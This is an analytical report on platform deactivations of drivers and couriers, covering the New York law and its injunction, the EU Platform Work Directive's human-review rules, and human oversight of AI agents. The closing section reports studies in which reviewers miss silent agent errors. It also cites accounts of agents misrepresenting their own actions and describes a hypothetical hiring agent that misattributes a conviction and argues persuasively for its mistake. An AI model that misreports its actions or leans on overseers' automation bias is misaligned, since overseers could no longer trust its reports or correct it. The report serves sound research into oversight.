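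The law would also let drivers deactivated since July 2019 ask for their accounts back. According to Quartz, Uber says this could bring requests from more than 12,000 people, and that it had no reason to keep many of their records. Under the proposed rules, Uber could respond by giving its reasons or putting the driver on a waiting list, and would owe no back pay. If each request took three hours, 12,000 would take 36,000 hours, or about 20 employees working for a year, a real expense but one Uber could afford.

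### Why a judge blocked the New York law

Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026. On 21 July Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the city from enforcing the law while the case continues.

The ruling relied on the Contract Clause of the US Constitution, which limits the power of states and cities to pass laws that interfere with existing contracts. A law that substantially impairs a contract must serve a significant public purpose by reasonable means. Woods found it likely that the New York City law "substantially impairs" the companies' contracts with drivers (*Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft In Dispute Over New York Deactivation*, Mealey's, 2026). On the public purpose, he wrote that the companies would probably succeed in showing that the law "protects a narrow class of drivers" (Wiessner, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*,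 2026).

Whether the class is narrow depends partly on the period. In a single year the companies remove only a small share of New York's drivers. But the 12,000 that Uber says it has removed since 2019 equal 15% of the roughly 80,000 active in the city at any one time, though they are a smaller share of everyone who drove in those seven years, because many people came and went. Drivers who never lose an account may also benefit from knowing that they can't lose it without a reason. The judge's view is easier to defend if the test is how many people would get an account back.

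The two court rulings don't contradict each other. The Seattle appeal was about speech and vagueness, so Seattle's win gives New York little help with the Contract Clause. According to Law360, a group of unions and workers' advocates has asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to lift the injunction. The law was still blocked in early November 2026.

New York's companion law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January 2027. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop it on 28 October. Amazon cited the July injunction and called deactivations "rare". It deactivated about 2,100 of its roughly 73,400 New York delivery drivers, or 2.9%, while Instacart deactivated about 5% of 12,000 workers in a year. If Amazon's figure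 is also annual and every driver faces the same risk, someone who delivers for Amazon for five years has about a 14% chance of being deactivated.

### The companies' safety argument

Uber and Lyft say Local Law 52 would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some accused of sexual misconduct, according to CTV News. Uber specifically objects that a driver could use the 14 days' notice to retaliate against the passenger who complained. The driver may know where that passenger lives. Even if retaliation were rare, fear of it could stop passengers from reporting assaults, and the company would lose its main way of finding out about them.

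The companies also object to sharing evidence. Josh Gold of Uber told Straight Arrow (*Ride-share rivals unite to fight new law protecting drivers*) that the law would require "disclosure of sensitive safety reports to the very individuals accused of abuse". In the suit over Local Law 34, Instacart argues that a worker can identify the customer from even limited detail. Uber argues, as it did in Amsterdam, that explaining fraud decisions would help people cheat.

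Uber and Lyft say that safety and fraud account for more than 92% of deactivations, according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*. The figure doesn't show how many of those accusations were true. Deactivations for "fraud" can include cases where a reviewer mistook a genuine licence for a forgery, as happened in Chicago.

The companies also have legal reasons for caution. Passengers who say drivers sexually assaulted them have sued Uber, arguing that it did too little to protect them. A company that doesn't deactivate a driver after a credible warning could face a similar claim if the driver attacks someone else. It would be unfair to hold the company responsible for that attack if a city had forced it to wait before deactivating the driver.

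### What the exceptions cover

New York's law would let a company act immediately in such a case. It allows immediate deactivation over alleged violence, sexual assault or harassment, according to intro.nyc's bill summary, *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024). The proposed rules also allow it for account sharing, a pattern of repeated fraud, and any driver whom the company reasonably considers an unreasonable risk to public health or safety.

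The 92% figure therefore helps the companies' case less than it seems to. If nearly all deactivations involve safety or fraud, the law's exceptions might cover most of them, and the 14-day wait would apply to relatively few drivers. This should also worry the law's supporters, because a driver the company wrongly accuses of repeated fraud would get no advance notice.

Borderline complaints are harder. Suppose three passengers in a month report that a driver asked whether they lived alone. None of them alleges an assault, but together the reports are alarming. The company would have to decide whether the driver posed an unreasonable risk, and might have to defend that decision later. A cautious company would probably block the driver, but one worried about back pay might wait for another report.

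Even when an exception applies, the company must still prove just cause afterwards. This requirement may put passengers at greater risk than the notice period does, because Uber doesn't require corroboration for reports of sexual assault. If, for example, 90 of 100 such reports were true, removing all 100 drivers would put ten innocent people out of work. If arbitrators then reinstated 20 drivers because the company couldn't prove its case, including all ten innocent ones, ten guilty drivers would return as well.

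The proposed rules offer a reasonable compromise on privacy. A company could redact details that would identify a passenger if it reasonably believed disclosing them could cause harm. It could also keep its fraud-detection methods confidential. An arbitrator, a court or the city could see the redacted material and check whether the company had hidden too much. But a driver who can't learn which trip a complaint concerns may be unable to answer it, as happened to the Australian courier Zeeshan Aslam Khan.

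Deactivations can also make the streets less safe. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York delivery workers, says companies use the threat of deactivation to make couriers go faster. Lebowitz reports no figures for how many crashes this causes. The concern is plausible where couriers believe they could lose their accounts over a late delivery, but much less so for deactivations over theft or harassment.

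### Blocking at once or waiting

A rough calculation shows why the right response depends on the accusation. Suppose a platform flags 100 drivers who each earn $100 a day, half of the accusations are true, and a review takes 14 days. Blocking all 100 immediately costs the 50 innocent drivers a total of $70,000 in lost earnings, whatever the accusation.

The cost of letting everyone work until the review ends differs greatly between the two kinds of accusation. For assault, we assume that 2% of the 50 guilty drivers would assault another passenger during the 14 days, which makes one expected assault, and that an assault costs $1 million. For a document mismatch, the harm comes from drivers with forged papers staying on the road for two more weeks, which we assume costs $200 per guilty driver.

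| For 100 flagged drivers, half of them guilty | Assault report | Document mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Income that innocent drivers lose if the platform blocks everyone at once | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Expected harm if everyone works until the review ends | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Block at once | Wait |

All of these numbers are assumptions, but the conclusion about assault doesn't depend much on them. Let *p* be the share of accusations that are true, *W* the income an innocent driver loses during the review, and *H* the expected harm from leaving a guilty driver on the road. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*). For assault, *W* is $1,400 and *H* is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000, so blocking is cheaper if more than about 6.5% of accusations are true.

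For documents, *H* is $200, so blocking is cheaper only if more than 87.5% of the flags are correct. The platforms haven't published how accurate their document flags are. The threshold also depends on the assumed harm. Some drivers forge a licence because the state revoked theirs for drunk driving. If such cases raised *H* to $5,000, blocking would be cheaper if more than about 22% of the flags were correct. Before blocking drivers over documents, a platform should therefore know how often its flags are correct and what drivers with forged documents were hiding.

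Using a single rule for both accusations would cost more than using a separate rule for each. By the table's figures, always waiting would add $930,000 for the assault reports, and always blocking would add $60,000 for the documents.

Faster review lowers the cost of either choice. If the platform could check a document with the licensing office in one day, blocking all 100 drivers would cost the innocent ones $5,000 instead of $70,000. Waiting would still be better, at about $700, but a wrong choice would do far less damage. An assault investigation can't always be that quick, since the company may need to speak to the passenger, the driver and the police.

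The label on an accusation is a poor guide to the right response, because platforms use "fraud" both for a stranger driving on someone else's account and for a licence that lacks a middle initial. A better rule would base the response on what harm the driver could do during the review if the accusation were true, and on how quickly someone could check it.

Even when an immediate block is justified, an innocent driver loses income, and someone has to bear that loss. A state bill published by the New York State Senate would deny back pay for the first 15 days if a company fails to substantiate an allegation of egregious misconduct. A driver who earned $100 a day would lose $1,500 over a false accusation. This limit on back pay is presumably meant to keep companies from hesitating to block a driver accused of assault. A fund paid for by a small fee on every trip could compensate innocent drivers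 from the first day without giving any one company a reason to hesitate.

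## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require of human oversight?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform normally has two weeks to answer. But the directive doesn't say what the human has to examine or record, so a company could formally meet many of its duties even if its reviewers approved every automated flag. Most workers can't rely on the new rules yet, because a directive takes effect through national laws and only four of the 27 member states had adopted theirs by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

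### A person has to take the decision

The central rule, in Article 10(5), is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. A company can't avoid it by arguing that its contracts make automation necessary or that the worker consented. The rule also doesn't depend on Article 22, so it would still apply if the EU loosened that article.

The rule covers temporary blocks as well as permanent deactivations. The directive's preamble describes restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including their access to assignments. Instant fraud blocks like those the Dutch authority fined Uber for would therefore break the rule, even if each lasted only an hour.

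The directive makes no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, someone has to be on duty to block the driver. This seems reasonable, since the person on duty can act within minutes and the directive imposes no notice period. The rule makes less sense for expired licences, because software can compare two dates as well as a person can. If 300 licences expire in a day and an employee spends two minutes on each, the platform uses ten hours of staff time that would do more good on suspected forgeries.

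The rule's reach beyond blocked accounts is less clear. Foodinho's scoring system let couriers with high scores book hours first, which limited the work available to everyone else. If every limit of that kind needed a human decision, no platform could distribute orders by software. The rule also covers decisions of "equivalent detriment", so courts may ask whether the effect on the courier is as bad as a suspension.

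The bigger gap is that the directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision, which leaves unclear whether an employee who clicks "approve" on every flag has taken one. European guidance already treats that sort of approval as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a court would probably apply at least the same standard here, since the directive adds to the GDPR's protections. But the worker would still need evidence of what the employee did, which Uber failed to produce for three of the four drivers in Amsterdam.

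### What a platform must disclose in advance

Articles 7 to 9 apply before anyone has lost an account. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to analyse workers' emotional state or private conversations, predict whether someone will join a union, or infer characteristics such as ethnicity, health or migration status. It also bars them from collecting data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, so software couldn't flag a driver because of where their phone was on a day off.

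Article 7 also bans identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. It doesn't ban comparing a new selfie with the same worker's earlier picture, if the comparison is otherwise lawful. Uber's identity check works this way, so the ban wouldn't have helped Pa Edrissa Manjang, the courier whose selfies it repeatedly rejected. Article 7 removes some bad grounds for a flag, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from accepting mistaken flags based on permitted data.

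Under Article 8, a platform must assess the risks its systems pose to workers' data protection rights, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give the representatives the finished assessment. A union could then compare the process the company describes with what its members experience. On its own, though, an assessment mostly records what the company intends to do. For example, the review protocols that Uber described to the Amsterdam appeal court would have looked good in an impact assessment.

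Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers, by their first day, which decisions its software makes or supports, which main parameters the software uses and how much each one counts. The platform must also list the grounds for restricting, suspending or terminating an account. Workers' representatives get a detailed version of this information before the platform introduces or changes a system, and authorities can demand it at any time.

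The words "or supports" mean that a company owes the information whether software took the decision or only helped a person take it. Workers therefore no longer have to prove that a decision was automated before they can learn how the software contributed to it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, driver 3 in Amsterdam had no right to an explanation of the software's logic because an interview had made human involvement plausible.

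Article 9 also lets workers have the platform send their data, including ratings, directly to someone else for free. A union in Europe could therefore ask the platform to send its members' records, whereas the Seattle drivers' union relied on an outside company to copy them.

### Reviewers and the two-year evaluation

Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Under Article 10(2), these people need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override the software's decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing it. Without this protection, reviewers would have good reason to approve every flag, because they could be punished if a driver they cleared later turned out to be a fraudster.

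Adequate staffing is much easier to check than competence or authority. A company can produce training certificates to show that its reviewers are competent and a policy to show that they have authority, but neither document shows whether they ever use that authority. Staffing can be checked from a few figures. If ten reviewers handle 2,400 flags a day in eight-hour shifts, they have at most two minutes per flag on average. An inspector can see from this that they have too little time to investigate complicated fraud cases.

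At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including whether it treats them equally. Workers' representatives take part and receive information about the results. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights or that there is a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps to prevent more such decisions. It may have to change the system or stop using it.

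This duty is the most likely to expose a reviewer who merely confirms flags, because it covers many decisions together. The evaluators could have investigators recheck a random sample of flags without seeing the software's conclusion. If the investigators cleared far more workers than the ordinary reviewers had, the representatives would have strong evidence that the ordinary review isn't working.

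But the directive doesn't require a random sample, an error rate or an independent evaluator. A company could report the average length of its suspensions, add a survey of workers and say it had evaluated the impact. The representatives could object, but Article 10 gives them no veto over the method and no explicit right to open individual files. The next evaluation could also be two years away, and by then a faulty rule that wrongly suspended ten people a week could have affected more than 1,000.

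### Reasons, review and correction

Article 11 covers what happens once software has taken or supported a decision. For a restriction, suspension or termination, the platform must send written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. This deadline doesn't give the worker time to correct a mistake before losing income, whereas the 14 days' notice in Seattle's ordinance for delivery workers can.

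Workers can also ask for an explanation and discuss the decision with a contact person. In Chicago, Aiesha Knowles phoned Uber about eight times without reaching anyone who could fix the problem with her licence. The directive requires the contact person to have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but it doesn't require them to be able to restore an account.

If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a written reply within two weeks that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". Article 11 doesn't use those words for the original statement of reasons. A company might therefore argue that "fraudulent activity" is enough at first and that it owes the details only if the worker objects. Three of the Amsterdam drivers received messages about that vague. Even a worker who objects immediately could lose two weeks' income while waiting for a reason specific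 enough to contest.

Article 11 ("Human review") doesn't require a new reviewer, so the team that approved the deactivation could reread the same file and reach the same conclusion. The team would have to explain that conclusion in more detail, which might lead a conscientious reviewer to notice a mistake but would do less to change the mind of someone who trusts the automated flag.

The platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, but a decision can be wrong without infringing them. An employee may have a right under national law not to lose a job without a valid reason, but a self-employed driver often has no equivalent right. If a platform treats that driver's genuine licence as a forgery, the driver might have to argue that this breaks another rule, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. That argument seems strong in a licence case, but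 it is harder to make when a company accurately records that a courier took 50 minutes over a delivery and draws the wrong conclusion. Seattle's ordinance and the Australian rules deal with this more directly by making the company show that the alleged violation or misconduct probably happened.

The deadline for correction is also confusing. The platform has to act "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision", which appears to mean the original deactivation. A worker who waits ten days before asking for a review may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction. National laws could fix this by counting the two weeks from the day the platform finds the infringement.

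If the platform can't correct the decision, it must offer compensation. Article 18 separately entitles workers to compensation for damage caused by breaches of their rights under the directive, which could include income lost before the platform restored the account. Article 11 also requires the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software. For example, if a driver proves that a licence without a middle initial is genuine, the company should also change the check so that it doesn't reject similar licences.

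### Which rights cover the self-employed

The directive's limits on data, disclosure duties and rule that a human must decide apply to automated management of self-employed people, such as drivers, as well as employees. Its rules on health and safety and on consulting workers about new systems cover only employees.

Article 11's rights to written reasons and review don't apply to "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms. A business user can be an individual who offers services to consumers professionally, which describes many self-employed drivers. But the 2019 regulation covers only online intermediaries, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an Uber service in Spain was a transport service. Uber's drivers may therefore keep their rights under Article 11, while self-employed drivers on an app that only connects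 passengers with licensed taxis might lose them.

Business users have other protections under the 2019 regulation, including a right to reasons and, on larger platforms, a complaints procedure. The directive requires a human to decide whether to block a business user, but because of the exception, it doesn't entitle the user to written reasons, which might show whether the human looked at the evidence.

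Self-employed people also have a weaker position in the two-year evaluation. The directive requires platforms to involve "workers' representatives", which it defines as the representatives of employees. Representatives of the self-employed can obtain information about the evaluation where national law recognises them, but they have no right to take part. A platform that treats all its couriers as self-employed may therefore have no representatives to involve.

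This is one reason employment status matters for deactivation. The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the company then has to prove otherwise. A courier who is classified as an employee may also gain the protection of national dismissal law, which lets a judge decide whether the reason for the deactivation was good enough.

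### Which duties leave evidence

A reviewer could approve every fraud flag without opening the file. The table shows what an outsider could use to detect this, and how the company could still appear to comply.

| Duty | What an outsider could check | How a company could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Who decided, when, and which files they opened | An employee clicks "approve" |
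| Impact assessment | Whether the described process matches workers' experience | It describes careful reviews that rarely happen |
| Disclosure of grounds and parameters | Whether the stated grounds match the reasons workers receive | It lists broad grounds such as "fraud" |
| Reviewers with power to override | Flags per reviewer, and the share they reject | It provides training and a power nobody uses |
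| Two-year evaluation | How the evaluators chose cases and what errors they found | It reports averages without reopening any files |
| Written reasons | The date, and whether the letter mentions specific facts | It sends a standard accusation on time |
| Reply to a review request | Whether the reply deals with the worker's evidence | It repeats the accusation in more detail |
| Correction | Whether the account is open and the faulty rule has changed | It restores one account and keeps the rule |

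The deadlines are the easiest requirements to enforce, because workers have the letters and can check the dates. But the timing of a letter doesn't show whether the decision was right or whether anybody thought about it. In this example, a driver with a genuine licence could receive reasons on the first day, speak to a contact person and get a detailed reply two weeks later. Even if the driver then proved that the licence was genuine and won back the account, the reviewer could go on approving every flag.

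Someone has to compare many decisions to expose a habit of approving them without proper review. A union could collect 300 deactivation letters and find that 280 contain the same paragraph. Differently worded letters would be weak evidence of proper review, since software can vary the wording. A data protection authority could also check how long each file was open. It can use the GDPR's investigative powers and fines to enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters.

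Under Article 21, national courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. In a case like the Amsterdam one, a judge could ask for the reviewers' logs instead of relying on what the company chose to submit. The directive doesn't explicitly require companies to keep such logs, but the GDPR requires them to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, so a platform would have trouble explaining why it had no record of its reviews.

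Article 17 of the directive requires platforms to tell authorities and representatives how many people work through them and, on request, those people's average hours and income. It should also require platforms to report how many suspensions they impose, how long these last and how many they reverse, but it doesn't. Those figures wouldn't show how many mistakes went uncorrected, but they would give authorities and representatives reason to question a platform whose reviewers reject one flag in 10,000.

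### How the human decision became a rule

The European Commission's December 2021 proposal for the directive already required platforms to have trained staff monitor the software, give workers written reasons for decisions, and review those decisions on request. But it didn't require a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate an account, so software could have closed an account and left a person to review the case afterwards.

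The final directive reverses that order, which is the most important change for deactivated workers. It also replaces a duty to evaluate automated decisions "regularly" with a duty to do so at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. However, the negotiators weakened the deadline for answering review requests. The Commission had wanted platforms to answer within one week, with the option of two weeks for small and medium-sized companies, but the final version gives every platform two weeks.

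Parliament's negotiating position of early 2023 called for human oversight of decisions affecting working conditions in general. But the final rule requires a human decision only for restrictions, suspensions, terminations and equally harmful decisions. Software can still set pay and allocate jobs, though workers can ask for an explanation.

The Council, which represents the member states, took longer to agree, mostly because of employment status. WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024) records that 22 countries endorsed a common position on 12 June 2023, with Estonia and Germany among the five that did not. That position included rights to an explanation and a review. The Council reached a deal with Parliament that December, but too few governments supported it. The compromise that passed in 2024 let each country decide, under its own law, which facts indicate that a platform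 controls its workers. *Zero for 27* (2026), a blog post by Thoughts of European, reports that no government voted against the directive in the final vote on 14 October 2024 and only Germany abstained.

The platforms campaigned mainly against the presumption of employment, which could have required them to pay for benefits such as sick leave. They probably found it easier to accept the requirement that a person decide before a worker is deactivated. Uber had been saying for years that people reviewed its serious decisions, so it would have been awkward for the company to argue that this requirement was unworkable.

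The unions have since turned to how governments write the directive into national law. In a position paper, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warned against "new procedural hurdles or empty rights on paper". It was defending the directive's core rules generally, particularly the presumption of employment, but the warning also fits the oversight rules, because a national law could copy Article 10(5) word for word and still leave workers unable to find out what the human did.

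### Four countries met the deadline

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted their laws in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three countries. The difference is Lithuania, whose parliament passed its changes on 1 December, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Those changes take effect in January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Simet and Bacciarelli also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft,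 and that France's labour minister had said the country would be late.

The countries that acted differed in how far they meant to go. A Lithuanian member of parliament told ELTA that the country was going slightly beyond the minimum. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said the government was adopting the directive in its minimal form to protect the freedom to do business, according to Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*. Keldo also acknowledged the problem the law addresses, that automated systems can restrict people's access to work without giving them a good way to question the decision. Slovakia's law requires platforms to give the labour inspectorate figures such as the number of workers and their income and hours, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). Adding suspensions and reversals to those reports would be a fairly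 small change.

In a country that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a driver generally can't sue a private company for breaking the directive itself. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the driver can still use the GDPR. In some cases the driver could also seek damages from the government for failing to implement the directive. None of these is as simple as relying on a national law that requires a human to decide.

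The EU Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a whistleblower directive. On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to adopt the platform rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

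### The Czech draft and the German debate

The Czech government's draft law follows the directive closely, and the government hoped to bring it into force on 1 January 2027. According to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, platforms would have to appoint someone with authority to override automated decisions and answer review requests within two weeks. They would have another two weeks to correct a decision found to infringe a worker's rights, or two months to pay compensation. This seems to avoid a confusing feature of the directive, whose deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the review is finished.

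Szabová describes the human-decision rule as covering decisions to restrict or terminate a contract or cancel an account. The directive also covers temporary account suspensions. If the Czech law is as narrow as that description, software might still be able to block a courier for a week while a person considers whether to make the block permanent. But the draft requires written reasons for suspensions, so the difference may only come from how Szabová condensed the rule.

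Ordinary fines would range from 200,000 to 3 million Czech koruna (up to about €120,000), while data protection breaches could cost €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A large platform could treat the ordinary fine as a business expense, so it would matter a great deal whether the authorities classified a missing human decision as a labour violation or a data protection one.

In Germany, the debate has focused on subcontractors. The federal government was considering requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, later called for a draft law and suggested such a requirement for food delivery. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea.

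Subcontracting also makes it harder to tell who made a decision. Suppose a platform's software flags a courier who is employed by a small delivery firm. The platform stops sending orders, and the firm's manager, who has no access to the fraud data, signs a dismissal letter because there is no more work. The manager has ended the contract without anyone checking the flag. The directive requires countries to give subcontracted workers the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, so a human at the platform should have decided whether to stop the orders. Direct employment would make this easier to enforce, because the company that held the evidence would also have to justify the dismissal.

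## How far do the findings carry over to AI agents?

The findings carry over best to AI agents whose decisions affect people who notice and can complain, as deactivated drivers can, and badly when the people harmed never learn that anything went wrong. The disputes also don't show why reviewers missed mistakes that look obvious afterwards. Experiments can help explain this because the experimenters know which of the software's answers are wrong.

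### Experiments on people who check software

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, who were real people who had already taken part in a test. Human resources staff tried to hire the person who had done more sums in five minutes, and bankers tried to lend to the person who would repay more. One group had no AI, a second got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

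Participants often overrode the models. They chose an applicant whom a model strongly preferred only about 55% of the time, and they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Human resources staff with the discriminatory model picked applicants who averaged 60 correct sums, but following its recommendations would have raised the average to 65. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, calls this unwillingness to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on, so the models' lead over the professionals may be exaggerated.

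The discriminatory advice still did harm by making participants less likely to choose Italians. The researchers had told these participants that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, yet they rated its fairness as highly as the other group rated the fair model's. People can evidently ignore much of a model's useful advice and still pick up its bias.

A high rejection rate shows that reviewers use their power to override the software, but not that they judge flags well. A reviewer who cleared 45% of flagged drivers at random would reinstate 45% of the cheats along with 45% of the innocent drivers.

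A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found that people copied biased advice more readily, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates in each of four rounds, the first without advice. One remedy reduced the bias by 13%. Neither experiment closely resembles fraud review. Choosing between applicants carries little personal risk, but a reviewer who clears a driver may be blamed if the driver turns out to be cheating.

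It also matters whether reviewers see the software's reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), along with an AI's answers, some of which were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
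| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

All four rows are consistent with an AI that answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers would therefore have done better by accepting all of them. People who also saw an AI explanation were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI, but still missed more than half of its errors.

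A platform might therefore gain more from telling reviewers why the software flagged a driver than from adding a second reviewer. But the gain would probably be smaller than on the LSAT, where the question contains everything needed to check the reasoning. An explanation of a fraud flag can be logical and still omit a relevant fact, such as a road closure that forced the driver to take a detour.

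### Errors that nothing announces

Two other studies looked at agents that carry out a whole task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, even when they felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

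*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. When participants used the usual display, which lists the agent's steps, they missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

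A driver's complaint is rather like a failed software check, since it gives the company a reason to look at a file again. It is a weaker signal because a fraud reviewer may well suspect that a driver accused of fraud is lying, while a programmer has no reason to suspect deception when a check fails.

The experiments make it plausible that conscientious reviewers confirmed mistaken flags, but they can't show whether Uber's reviewers deferred to the software, made their own mistakes or hardly looked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks. None of the experiments above tested people who review fraud flags all day under a quota.

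### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan raised the general problem before any of these experiments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

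The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the first criticism, because professionals who were free to reject discriminatory advice did not prevent its effects. Uber's public defence fits the second criticism. The company has repeatedly answered complaints about its software by pointing to human review, but it could not substantiate that review for three of the four drivers in Amsterdam.

The LSAT results count against a sweeping version of the first criticism, because people with good explanations did better than the AI alone. The Seattle cases do too, because union representatives with records and the driver's own account found errors that company staff had missed. The conditions of review seem to matter more than any fixed human limit. Time is one such condition. Green has remarked that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025),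 in *Green*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers need training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding it shouldn't harm their careers.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and for ending working relationships, so the rule should cover much of the software that platforms use to deactivate workers. Companies that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

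These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, but not how many errors they must catch. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew about the risk of discrimination and could ignore the model's advice. Those conditions satisfy much of the article, yet the advice still led participants to choose fewer Italians. Companies could use the delay to test their overseers. If a company mixed 100 files with known errors into the ordinary work and the overseers caught 30, it would know that their training or the files they were given needed improving.

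### How an agent differs from a fraud flag

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to screen job applications. The agent reads each CV, searches the web for the applicant's work history, emails former employers and sends rejections. One applicant shares a name with someone convicted of fraud. The agent finds a news report about the conviction, attributes it to the applicant and recommends rejection.

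Volume is a bigger problem here than in deactivation. If the agent handles 500 applications a day and takes 30 steps on each, approving every step at ten seconds each would take about 42 hours a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the likely result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The employer would probably have someone check only the final recommendation, even though the mistake happened earlier, during the web search.

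The reviewer also depends on the agent for the evidence. In a deactivation dispute, a reviewer can check the trip records, which exist whether or not the fraud software flags anyone. The hiring agent, by contrast, chooses what to look up and writes the summary, which may misstate what the agent did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failures, including some in which agents misrepresented their own actions. In this case the summary would list a fraud conviction for the applicant, and a reviewer who read nothing else would have no reason to object.

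An agent can also argue for its mistakes, whereas a rating of 4.49 comes with no argument. For example, the agent can write a fluent paragraph on why a fraud conviction rules someone out of a job handling money. A good record may make such arguments harder to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human and AI advisers tried to persuade people of answers that were sometimes false. A helpful track record made the AI advisers more persuasive, but not the human ones. A hiring agent might therefore be more convincing after six months of being right, even when it confuses two people with the same name.

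Speed matters mainly because some decisions can't be undone. Uber can restore an account within minutes of finding a mistake, though that doesn't replace the lost income. An employer can't easily take a job back once it has given it to someone else. If an agent can reject one applicant and make an offer to another on the same afternoon, the rejected applicant has no time to appeal, so any useful check has to come before the rejection.

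Agents do have an advantage in record-keeping. They can log every search, message and file they open, and an investigator can often run the same case again with one detail changed. If the agent approves the applicant once the investigator removes the news report, the cause is clear. Nobody can rerun a decision that two employees made in Kraków in 2019. But a log helps only if someone has a reason to read it, and it may contain sensitive details about the applicant that the employer should not keep for long.

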